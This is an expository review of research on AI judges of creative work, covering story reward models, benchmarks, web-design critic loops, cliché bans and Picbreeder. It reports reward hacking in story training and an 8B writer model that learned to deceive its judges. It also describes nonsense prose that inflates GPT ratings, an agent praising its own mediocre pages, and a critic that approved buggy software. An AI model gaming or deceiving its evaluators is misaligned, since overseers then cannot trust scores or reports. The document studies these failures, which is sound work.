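Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs to see why stories won. The winners often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. Many losers were dry or confusing, and one science-fiction story had too many characters to follow. Stories seldom lost because of grammatical errors, so the votes measure more than correctness. They probably also favour stories that work on a quick read, and a quiet story in the manner of Chekhov could easily lose to one built on a good joke.

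Votes also have social causes. Fein and colleagues cite research that people upvote partly to express themselves or to be kind, and reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. The rule about posting order corrects for one distortion, but it also discards every pair in which the earlier story won, including those where the earlier story was better.

To test whether the reward model could judge new stories, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The reward model chose the best and worst story in each set, and 46 crowd workers compared the two. They preferred its top choice 57% of the time and its bottom choice 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

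That is a small margin for the two extremes of a set of 64. One likely reason is that AI stories from one prompt differ less than stories by different people on a forum. But a developer would use the reward model on this kind of text, so 57% is a better guide to its usefulness than 78%.

### Matching for correctness and length

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove the easy clues. Its test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres, including fiction, poetry, scripts and advertising. Twenty AI models wrote the texts, and a filter removed about 15% for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the test if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores were at least a point apart,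 and the lengths were not too different.

Ordinary reward models, which take in a text and output only a number, averaged 52.7%, barely above guessing. Ying and colleagues contrast this with the 95% that reward models reach on RewardBench, a test of safety, factual accuracy and following instructions. They report 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The full results are less tidy:

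| Reward model | How it judges | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Score only | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Score only | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Score only | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Score only | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasons first | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasons first | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasons first | 81.8% | 73.3% |

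The 52.7% is an average over four models and two languages, while the 81.8% is one model's score in one language. Averaged the same way, the models that reason get 64.6%, so the gap is 12 points instead of 29. AceMath is also a strange choice for this test, because it is designed to score maths answers. AceMath's English results match Skywork-Gemma's exactly in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

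The fall to 52.7% suggests that much of ordinary reward models' success on other tests comes from catching mistakes. If the theatre used one to choose between two essays for its programme, it might reliably reject an essay with a wrong date but be no help when both essays were competent. Such a model may still be able to learn taste, since LitBench's best score-only model reached 78% after training on stories.

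The preferences in these pairs may also reflect more than taste. The guidelines let annotators score a text 1 for awkward wording or for being in the wrong language. In the Chinese pairs, the median score was 3 for winners and 1 for losers, so some losers may have had obvious faults. Although the researchers describe the pairs as matched for length, the lengths of the English winners varied three times as much as those of the losers.

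Ying and colleagues emphasize how much the models' scores varied across genres. AceMath, for example, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But the percentages imply that there were only about 11 Chinese poems, so 18.2% means two correct out of 11. With so few poems, random guessing would often score about 15 points above or below 50%.

On the English scripts, 13 of the 14 general AI models that judged the pairs without special training picked the annotators' choice less than half the time. There were only about 23 scripts, but independent judges guessing at random would rarely produce such a lopsided result. The models may share a preference that the annotators don't, or the annotators may have had unusual taste in scripts.

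Other researchers now treat some of these verdicts as the correct answers when they test AI judges. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 263 of the pairs this way. A judge scores well on these pairs by agreeing with a few people who spent eight hours learning to apply the same scale.

### Whether reasoning helps a judge

A judge that explains its verdicts is appealing because people can read the explanations, but it is unclear whether it also judges better. Ying and colleagues found almost no relation between reasoning ability and accuracy among the 14 general models. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese. With 600 Chinese pairs, 42% is too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be chance, so o3 seems to have tended to prefer the texts that the annotators liked less. Fein and colleagues found that training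 a judge to reason before its verdict lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, got the opposite result at the Chinese company Alibaba. They started with more than 4,000 story pairs that professional screenwriters had judged, and added pairs on which several strong AI models agreed. On 500 test pairs, their reasoning judge agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a score-only model of the same size, 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

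The amount of human data may explain part of the conflict. Fein and colleagues had about ten times as many human preferences, which may be enough for a model to learn a forum's taste without reasoning about it. Nobody has tested this by varying the amount of data on one set of stories.

### Learning from experts' edits

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used edits rather than choices between paragraphs, because choosing between two bad paragraphs shows which is less bad but not how to write a good one. Their data came from 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that trained writers had revised, making about eight edits in each. They assumed that each revision was better than its draft, and they also had quality scores from 1 to 10 for both.

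They trained reward models on these paragraphs and tested them on 4,729 judgments from five datasets. Their best model averaged 74.3%. For comparison, they also tested Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text that has no training in judging quality:

| Dataset and what it compares | Edit-trained reward model | Pangram | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror: AI and human text | 99.8% | 100% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
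| Art or Artifice: AI text with AI or human text | 80.6% | 72.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| LAMP: AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 56.5% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Style Mimic: human and human text | 67.3% | 47.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| LM Arena: AI and AI text | 51.0% | 48.4% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 65.0% | 64.3% | 40.9% |

Pangram's perfect score on Synthetic Mirror means that the human text was the right answer every time. GPT-4o preferred the AI text in more than nine pairs out of ten. In one example from the paper, an AI model chose its own version of a restaurant scene over the original by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in 2022. (AI agents also tend to praise their own web designs.)

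The edit-trained model has the opposite problem. A person had worked on every text it learned to prefer, so it could do well on these pairs by recognising what sounds like AI. That skill doesn't help when people wrote both texts, and o3 does just as well there. Without Synthetic Mirror, the edit-trained model averages 67.9% and o3 averages 63.5%.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then asked nine professional writers to rank three versions of a text: an AI model's first draft, a random AI edit of it, and the edit that the reward model scored highest out of up to 20. All three came from AI models, so telling human writing from AI writing was not enough to rank them. The writers gave the highest-scoring edit an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the first draft 2.26.

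Overall, the writers preferred the text that the reward model scored higher 66% of the time, but their agreement depended on how far apart the scores were. When the scores were within half a point of each other, a single writer agreed with the model only 55% of the time, and when they were more than three points apart, 80%. So the theatre could reasonably use such a model to discard the worst drafts, but a lead of 0.3 points is only weak evidence that one draft is better than another.

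### Models trained on story rewards

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to train a writer, whereas the reward models discussed so far only picked among finished texts. The researchers started with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and collected 1,388 human-written stories from 100 anthologies. They derived each prompt from one of these stories. The model wrote five stories for each prompt, the researchers added the original human story to the group, and Gemini 3 Flash scored the stories against a rubric. Training made stories with above-average scores more likely. The human story usually scored higher than the model's attempts, so it gave the model something to learn from when those attempts were similar. The whole run cost just under $500.

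The rubric gives up to 100 points for qualities such as character, voice and pacing, and takes away up to 151 for faults such as clichés, clumsy dialogue and over-explanation. The researchers changed the reward twice to patch reward hacking they had noticed. They added "overwrought language" as a fault after models trained for the positive qualities wrote purple prose, and they scaled the reward by length because short stories got inflated scores for having fewer sentences in which to commit a fault.

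Two people then rated 60 stories, each paired with its prompt, without knowing which model wrote them. With ties counted as half a win, the trained model beat the original 67.5% of the time, with an error range of 55% to 80%. It was roughly even with Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size, winning 51.2% of the time.

Gemini 3 Flash favored the trained model more strongly than the two raters did. On a separate set of 45 prompts, its comparisons produced Elo ratings that imply a win rate of about 87% against the original and 68% against the larger model. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the raters' because the prompts differ, but a judge used in training may well overrate the model it helped to train. The raters also agreed with each other only moderately. They liked the trained model's voice and its attention to the prompt but complained of contradictions and heavy, jargon-filled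 language, so the penalty for overwrought prose had not solved the problem.

Li and colleagues used their reasoning judge to train a larger story-writing model, then had people compare its stories with others on 300 new prompts. The model won 59.1% of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost 25.4% and tied the rest. Part of that lead may come from the model's extra training on about 30 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of story-related text. To isolate the judge's contribution, they trained another version with the same method but a score-only reward. The version trained with the reasoning judge won 62.7% of comparisons between the two. This result is better evidence for the judge than its accuracy on the screenwriters' pairs.

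People often rate AI-made works above human ones in controlled studies, yet the same works can seem generic and hollow. To explain this, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* that language models systematically produce kitsch because of how developers train them. In their experiment, readers found AI stories kitschier than human ones after the researchers accounted for what each reader meant by "kitsch". If they are right, a model could win more comparisons while writing worse stories, at least by the standards of someone who dislikes kitsch.

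### When the judge knows the author

The two people who rated the POLARIS stories did not know who wrote them, and that precaution matters for AI judges too. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book from 1947 that tells one trivial anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of the exercises in English translation, had GPT-4 write its own version of each, and asked 556 people and 13 AI models which version better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw labels that swapped the authors:

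| Labels | People choosing the AI version | Models choosing the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. All 13 models were more biased than people were on average. The effect also appeared when 14 models judged texts written by all 14, at 25.8 points, so it did not depend on GPT-4's writing.

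One of the original labels named Queneau, but his fame alone probably doesn't explain the result. The models showed a similar bias when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when the labels credited the AI version to "an award-winning AI".

The shift is an error for this task, because the question was whether a passage matched a style such as Cockney or a sonnet, and the author's identity has little to do with that. The author may matter more to what a text means. Pease and Colton pointed out that a poem about childbirth may mean something different depending on who wrote it.

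Removing the label may not be enough for famous texts. *What is Good?* (2026), a study of how language models reason about literary quality, raises the possibility that a model favours a text because it recognises the source. Its literary examples include the opening words of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which probably appear many times in a model's training data.

Reputation can also bias a reward model through its training data. For a later version of their model, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors. They gave each of these a score of 10 and gave 7.5 to paragraphs that creative-writing students had published in literary magazines. The new model then scored award-winning authors well above AI models. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as evidence that it generalises from only five authors, but they had also trained it to give prize-winners' prose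 a 10, regardless of each paragraph's quality.

### Pseudo-literary nonsense

The text itself can mislead a judge, just as labels do. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star, describes tests by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. He began with three flat sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding bodily references, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models to rate their literary quality out of ten.

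The models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, consistently rated nonsense higher, even with reasoning on. One of the most extreme passages, which included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", got a high rating. Adding nonsense to an argument could also change how a model evaluated it, for better or worse.

The original sentences are deliberately dull, so it isn't absurd to prefer something more colourful, but a high rating for a passage with almost no meaning is harder to justify. Heilig argues that building aesthetic judgment into autonomous AI agents will make them seem irrational to people. He also found in his tests that such effects can pass from one version of a model to the next when models judge each other's work.

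Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved, agreed that this is a way to short-circuit an AI model's judgment. But he doubted that people are very different, since almost every form of intelligence has blind spots. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the tests prove that AI models have no taste, because plenty of human readers have admired prose they didn't understand. A proper comparison would require people to rate the same passages.

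Even if people were just as easily fooled by nonsense, the consequences could differ, because a single model may judge work for thousands of users with the same weakness each time. Shevlin warned that processes with little human oversight, such as academic journals' use of language models to review submissions, could be "ripe for exploitation".

Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025. Afterwards, he noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspected that someone at OpenAI had trained it to recognise them. If so, the model could pass his old test and still praise nonsense that uses different words.

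### Training against a judge

Heilig had to look for a weakness by hand, but training can find one automatically. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), at Meta and Yale, studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large AI model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of the truth so that they could measure every judge and writer against the same standard. It scored about 164,000 responses to a wide range of requests, on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges to predict those scores, then trained AI writers to get high scores from the smaller judges, and finally had gpt-oss-120b score the writers' work.

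Before any writer was trained, the smaller judges looked about equally good. Training the writers revealed large differences:

| Smaller judge | Agreement with the large judge (Krippendorff's alpha) | What the large judge thought of the trained writers |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 0.88 | Scores rose, then fell |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics from the large judge | 0.90 | Scores rose, then fell |
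| 8B, reasons, but never saw the large judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Scores did not stay high |
| 4B, reasons, and learned from the large judge's reasoning | 0.86 | High scores |
| 8B, reasons, and learned from the large judge's reasoning | 0.89 | High scores |

(The "B" stands for billions of parameters, a measure of a model's size.)

The judge with the highest agreement, 0.90, still led to reward hacking. Writers trained with it got nearly perfect scores from it while their ratings from the large judge fell. Two other judges had the same agreement, 0.86, but one led to reward hacking and the other didn't. Using a bigger score-only judge delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the writer's original behaviour didn't prevent it either.

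Liu and colleagues read the outputs behind the last two rows and found that a writer model with 8 billion parameters had learned to deceive the large judge. From the scores alone, the results would have looked like a success. The model deceived the judge consistently in more than 100 examples they checked by hand. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to guard against this, but the deception still worked.

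The deception also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which compares each model's responses with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. The 8B writer won about 90% of these comparisons, which put it ahead of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, but OpenAI made both it and gpt-oss-120b, so the two may share weaknesses. The writers that Liu and colleagues trained from two other starting models did less well on this benchmark, so the result shows that such deception is possible but not how often to expect it.

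### Why accuracy on fixed pairs is not enough

A test like LitBench measures how often a judge is right about stories that already exist. Training is a harder test of the judge because the writing model changes in response to its verdicts, so even a very rare mistake can become common.

Suppose one draft in 10,000 contains something that makes the judge give top marks to bad writing. LitBench's 2,480 test pairs could contain at most 4,960 different stories. If such stories were equally rare in the test, it would have only a 39% chance of including even one, and one wrong verdict would lower the judge's measured accuracy by 0.04 percentage points. A training run that samples a million drafts would produce about 100 such drafts, and each time the algorithm would make similar drafts more likely.

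The usual penalty for drifting may be too weak to stop this. Suppose that ordinary drafts score 4, flawed ones score 9 and the penalty strength β is 0.5. By the same formula as for image generators, training multiplies the odds of a flawed draft by exp(10), or about 22,000. If flawed drafts made up 0.01% of the output before training, they would make up about 69% afterwards. Image generators trained on preference scores had a similar problem when their colours became oversaturated.

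Accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. A judge that judges 60% of pairs correctly and guesses at random on the rest is 80% accurate. Its mistakes mostly cancel out over many drafts, so training on it still pushes the writer in the right direction. Another judge might be 99% accurate but always prefer drafts that use one particular trick. It would score higher on any fixed test but be more dangerous to train on.

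Choosing the best of several drafts is less likely to exploit a judge's flaws than training a model with that judge. Fein and colleagues selected from 64 stories, and Chakrabarty and colleagues from up to 20 edits, so their judges only scored drafts that a model would have written anyway. These tests support using the judges to choose drafts, but they are weaker evidence that a model could train with the same judges for thousands of steps without learning to exploit a flaw.

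The more direct test is to train a writer on the judge and have people read the results without knowing which model wrote them, as Rajendhran and colleagues did. Their test had only two readers and 60 stories, but the readers could notice heavy prose that the rubric had failed to prevent. A second AI judge costs less than human readers and can catch some problems, though in Liu and colleagues' experiment both judges brought in to check the writer were deceived.

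When people read the drafts also matters. In that experiment, the large judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose sharply. Someone who read a sample at step 500, found nothing wrong and stopped checking could have missed the change. A sudden jump in the scores is a good reason to read the drafts again, starting with the ones the judge scored highest.

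## A web design loop with a separate AI critic

An AI judge can also steer a generator without training it. The generator makes something, the judge criticises it, and the generator tries again with the criticism in its prompt. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, described a loop of this kind for designing web pages.

At first, Claude's pages worked but looked safe and predictable. And when he asked an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser) to evaluate its own page, it confidently praised work that a person could see was mediocre. So he had a second agent judge the pages. It was also Claude and still tended to rate AI-made work generously, but he found it far easier to make a separate critic sceptical than to make the designer critical of its own pages.

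### The four criteria

The engineer thought that "Is this design beautiful?" was too hard to answer consistently. He replaced it with four criteria:

- Design quality: whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with a distinct mood.
- Originality: whether a human designer would recognise deliberate choices. Template layouts and purple gradients over white cards fail.
- Craft: whether the spacing, contrast, colour harmony and hierarchy of type are technically sound.
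- Functionality: whether people can understand the page, find the main actions and complete their tasks.

He gave the first two more weight because Claude already did well on craft and functionality, while its designs were often bland. The weights compensate for one model's habits, so a model that made daring pages with illegible text would need the opposite emphasis.

Under Jordanous's SPECS procedure, evaluators also state their standards before testing a system. Here, though, the engineer gave the criteria to both agents, so the system being tested could read them. Even the first drafts, made before any criticism, were noticeably better than pages Claude made without the criteria in its prompt. Some of the improvement therefore came from the wording of the criteria, and the engineer's account doesn't separate that from the effect of the critic.

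### One cycle, and a Dutch museum

Each round has four steps:

1. The generator writes a working page from the user's prompt.
2. The critic opens the live page through a browser-control tool called Playwright, moves around it and takes screenshots.
3. The critic scores the page on each criterion and writes a detailed critique.
4. The generator reads the critique and either refines the design, if the scores are rising, or switches to a different look.

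He ran 5 to 15 rounds for each page. A full run could take up to four hours, partly because the critic used the page instead of looking at a single picture of it.

For his main example, he asked for a website for a Dutch art museum. By the ninth round, the generator had produced a clean, dark, polished page, roughly what he expected. In the tenth, it discarded that page and built a 3D room with a checkered floor and paintings on the walls. Visitors moved between galleries through doorways instead of scrolling or clicking. He had not seen a creative leap like that from a single-pass generation.

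The example shows that the loop can produce a surprise, but he picked it out as notable, and a run of nine rounds would not have produced it. It also isn't clear that visitors would like the design, since someone who only wants the opening hours may not enjoy walking through a gallery to find them. Functionality was one of the two criteria with less weight.

### How he calibrated the critics

The engineer calibrated the design critic with example designs and detailed breakdowns of their scores, so that its verdicts would match his preferences and its standards would stay steady from round to round. The critic was therefore calibrated to one engineer's taste, and he does not report how often its verdicts matched his.

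He used a different method on a second critic, which tested software. The same project had agents build whole applications, such as a program for making retro video games, and the critic clicked through them looking for bugs. In early runs it found real problems, then decided they weren't serious and approved the work. He read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions to address them. After several rounds its grading seemed reasonable to him, although it still missed small layout problems and some deeply buried bugs.

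With software, the engineer could usually check whether he or the critic was right. When an agent built the game maker without a critic, the characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the controls, which was clearly a fault and not a matter of taste. Correcting a design critic from its logs, by contrast, would bring it closer to the engineer's preferences, whether or not those were good. Music was even harder because Claude can't hear. The critic of a music program could report that users couldn't drag the audio clips, but it was less help with the music itself.

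Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, advises developers to compare model judges closely with human experts until the two rarely diverge, and then to keep checking the judges with occasional human review. It also suggests using a separate judge for each criterion, letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, and regularly reading the full records of what the agent and the judge did. Descript, which makes video-editing software, has its product team write the criteria and periodically calibrates its model judges against people.

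The design loop fell short of this in two ways. It used one person's preferences instead of several experts', and one critic scored all four criteria. But asking more experts would not settle everything. According to the guide, two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a good test. That standard works for bugs, but the designers in Hopkins and colleagues' study agreed only weakly about landing pages once every model could make a competent one, so someone would have to decide which designers the critic should follow. The checks would also have to continue, because a look that seems original this year may be a cliché next year.

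### Warning signs

Phrases in the criteria such as "the best designs are museum quality" pulled the pages toward one particular look, which the engineer hadn't fully anticipated. He presumably meant "museum quality" to raise the standard, but it can also describe a style.

The scores generally rose and then levelled off, but he regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. If the critic had also scored the middle version higher, keeping the top-scoring version would solve the problem. If it hadn't, its judgment differed from the taste he had calibrated it to, and only a person reviewing the earlier versions would notice. The pages also tended to become more complex as the generator responded to criticism. This is a risk whenever a critic has to find something to improve in every round.

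All this is one engineer's report on his own system. He didn't run a blind test in which other people compared the loop's pages with ordinary ones.

Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, ran a more controlled test of a similar loop at Amazon. They took 600 real requests for websites and had a small AI model write the pages. Claude 4.5 Sonnet criticised a picture of each page, and the small model turned the criticism into changes to the code. An AI judge then scored every version out of 10:

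| Version | Average score | Gain over first draft |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 5.24 | |
| Revised once without a critic | 5.32 | 1.5% |
| After one round with the critic | 5.56 | 6.2% |
| After two rounds | 5.64 | 7.8% |
| After three rounds | 5.69 | 8.7% |
| Highest-scoring version of each page | 6.17 | 17.8% |

The critic clearly helped, at least by the judge's scores, and most of the gain came in the first round. The 17.8% figure is less reliable, because picking the highest of four scores favors those that are high by chance. If the scores of equally good pages varied at random with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest of four would average about half a point above the mean, which is roughly the gap between the third round and the best version.

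Chance also inflates the apparent benefit of self-revision. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet revised its own pages, the best version came from a later round in 86% of tasks, but chance alone would give at least 75%, because three of the four versions came from later rounds and ties went to the later version.

Aesthetic quality was also only one of four parts of the score, alongside code quality and how well the page and the code each met the request. Sansford and colleagues checked the judge on 200 pairs of pages where people clearly preferred one page. It scored the preferred page higher in 69.5% of pairs, lower in 22%, and the same in the rest. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also found a significant gap between AI judges and human experts on web development, partly because the judges failed to recognise when two pages did the same job in different ways.

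Using a different model for the final evaluation may help. *ReLook* (2025) describes training a web-coding model with a visual critic from the Qwen family and evaluating it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that the results depend less on pleasing one judge. This may not be enough, since the writer that Liu and colleagues trained also deceived a judge that had no part in its training.

### Lists of banned clichés

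The engineer's originality criterion named a few clichés that should lower a page's score. Lists like this are tempting as specifications because people can often say what they are tired of before they can say what they want. A critic can also check a page against them fairly easily.

Anthropic's prompting advice suggests that a model told to avoid some overused design choices may settle on others. *Prompting for frontend aesthetics* (Rajasekaran, October 2025) tells Claude to avoid the fonts Inter, Roboto and Arial, and purple gradients on white. It also warns that Claude still tends to converge on another font, Space Grotesk. A second prompt in the same guide recommends Space Grotesk, along with the serif font Fraunces.

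By April 2026 Fraunces was on a list of overused fonts, along with Inter, Roboto and Arial. The list was in the instructions for Claude Design, a product for making prototypes, slides and other visual work that Anthropic launched that month. The developer Linas Valiukas read the instructions in his browser's network traffic and reported the list in *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat* (Valiukas). For his test site about surfing retreats, Claude Design used a different serif font with a palette of bone, ink and terracotta.

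That combination soon became a cliché too. By mid-2026, *Frontend Design*, Anthropic's published instructions for coding agents, identified three looks that AI designs kept repeating: a cream background with a serif headline and a terracotta accent, a near-black background with one bright accent, and a newspaper-like layout. A later version, in Tessl's *frontend-design* listing, has five, including pages cut into identical rounded cards. It adds that the terracotta is close to an accent colour Anthropic uses for Claude.

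This history doesn't prove that the bans caused the new clichés, because Anthropic also released new models in the meantime. But Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* states that instructions such as "don't use cream" tend to move the model to another fixed palette instead of producing variety. *WebViSE* (2026), on AI website generation, includes a prompt that forbids one such switch, simply replacing an unwanted dark background with cream or beige.

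Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured this kind of displacement with something easier to count: the names of characters. Their 20 AI models wrote 44,782 stories in four languages, under eight different methods for controlling names. The measure is the chance that two characters picked at random have the same name:

SR = Σ c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

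where N is the number of characters, c is how many of them share a given name, and the sum runs over all the names. Suppose there are ten characters, four called Elara and six with names of their own. SR is 12/90, or 0.13. If a developer bans "Elara" and the model calls all four of them Mira instead, the ban has worked perfectly and SR is still 0.13.

Fixed lists of banned names shifted the repetition onto new names. They also more than halved the share of names that appear in official name registers, because the models began to invent names. A better method was to have the model write the story with blanks, then propose several sets of names and estimate a probability for each. This alone cut SR by 89% on average. Adding a tracker that penalised names the model used often or had already used in the current batch increased the reduction to 95%. The chance of a match fell from 7.3% to 0.4%.

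For web pages, Anthropic similarly advises developers to specify a concrete alternative, down to the exact colours, or to have Claude propose four visual directions and let the user choose one. The theatre manager's "no blossom" is also a ban, which will keep blossom off the poster but might leave every draft showing a bare tree. Asking for four directions would probably give her more variety than adding more bans.

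Asking for options doesn't replace the tracker. The loop's critic scores one site at a time, so it could praise the same 3D gallery as original on every Dutch museum's site. Repeated looks are also harder to count than repeated names, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues leave creative variety beyond names as an open problem. The later version of Anthropic's instructions suggests a modest substitute, in which the agent keeps notes on what it has already tried.

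The model's explanations are a poor guide to whether a design is distinctive. *Design Theater* (2026) warns that AI design tools can produce similar pages while describing each as tailored to its users. Shin, Lee and Gao (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, argue that effortless generation makes designs more alike, and that tools should slow people down enough to question the default.

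### AI designs against award winners

The museum page impressed its engineer by comparison with Claude's usual work. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) set a higher standard by comparing AI images with professional award winners: 100 posters from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 303 works from the international ADC awards in fields such as packaging, books and branding.

An AI model, gpt-6.1-sol, reconstructed a short brief for each work, stating the subject and purpose but generally leaving the appearance open. Six image generators each made one picture from the brief. Then gpt-6.1-sol scored every image separately, including the award winners, without being told which was which. It gave marks for theme, originality, visual organisation, aesthetic expression and finish, and originality counted for 30% of the total. These are the results out of 100:

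| Source | Posters: overall | Posters: originality | ADC: overall | ADC: originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award winners | 78.3 | 77.2 | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| ArtArk | 79.6 | 71.4 | 80.7 | 75.8 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 75.8 | 63.6 | 79.7 | 74.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 75.2 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 72.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 75.1 | 62.9 | 79.5 | 73.3 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | 74.7 | 61.5 | 78.1 | 70.7 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 72.4 | 61.8 | 72.6 | 65.3 |

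All six generators scored below the winners on originality in both sets, which fits the Anthropic engineer's complaint that Claude's pages were competent but bland. On the posters, all six scored 6 to 13 points above the winners on visual organisation.

Only ArtArk beat the winners overall, and its result on the ADC works was nearly a draw, with 148 wins, 141 losses and 14 ties. Its lead disappears if originality counts for more than about 36% of the total on the ADC works, or 43% on the posters. The benchmark's code and data are in a GitHub account called ArtArk-AI, which suggests that the benchmark and the ArtArk system are connected.

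No designers rated the images. Chen and colleagues used a model as the judge because human evaluation is costly and subjective, and because they wanted others to be able to repeat the test. But some of the model's scores are hard to reconcile with the award juries' decisions. It gave 67 to a prize-winning poster for a swimming parade in Vienna, and between 69.5 and 82.5 to the six AI posters for the same event. The AI posters may have been better, but the model may also score tidy, legible designs above the kind that professionals find interesting, even though its instructions say that deliberate roughness can succeed. Some winners were also at a disadvantage because the model was given only the first picture on each work's award page, which might show one detail of a book or a package. Designers could help settle this by comparing a sample of the pairs without knowing which images had won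 awards.

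## Picbreeder and Botto, steered by choosing instead of by a stated goal

If the theatre manager can't write a useful brief because she only knows what she wants when she sees it, she could instead keep choosing the draft she likes best. Two art projects have worked this way. On the website Picbreeder, people bred pictures by picking their favourites. In Botto, people vote each week on AI-made images, mostly with points they get for holding a cryptocurrency, and the winner goes to auction.

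### Breeding pictures

Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist at the University of Central Florida, and his students opened Picbreeder to the public in August 2007. According to *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011), a visitor sees 15 pictures and clicks on the ones they like. The program replaces all 15 with variations and mixtures of those, and the visitor chooses again. When a picture seems good enough, the visitor publishes it. Anyone else can then "branch" it, which means starting from that picture instead of a random one.

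Picbreeder draws each picture with a small network of mathematical functions, which computes the colour of each point from its position and its distance from the centre. A bell curve in the network can make the left side mirror the right, and a sine wave can make stripes. An algorithm called NEAT creates the variations by changing the strength of connections and sometimes adding a new function, so pictures that start simple can become more complex.

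People tire of this kind of breeding after 10 to 20 generations, but branching gets around that limit. By August 2010, the average published picture had 151 generations behind it, from about ten successive sessions. An earlier website, the Living Image Project, pooled everyone's votes to decide each generation and got through 25 generations in 14 months.

Recognisable pictures on Picbreeder often came from ancestors that looked like something else. The best-known picture, the Skull, took 74 generations and descends from pictures resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Stanley was breeding an alien face when it turned into a race car, according to an article published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers. Most of the site's top-rated pictures had parents that were not top-rated, so a rule that kept only popular pictures would have removed many of their ancestors.

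Picbreeder's crowd was small. One user published more than 2,500 of the roughly 7,500 pictures, and ten users published over half of the top-rated ones. Secretan and colleagues acknowledge that Picbreeder could not match expert artists and that most visitors bred nothing.

### Making the Skull the goal

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, asked what would happen if the finished picture were the goal from the start. They took six pictures from Picbreeder and tried to breed them again with the same algorithm and the same kind of network. A formula replaced the human, comparing each candidate with the target pixel by pixel and favouring the closest matches as parents. They did 20 runs for each target, with 150 pictures per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15 and up to 30,000 generations per run.

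| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs (of 20) | Average generations in successful runs | Connections in the original | Average connections in the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | | 12 | |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | | 75 | |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | | 57 | |

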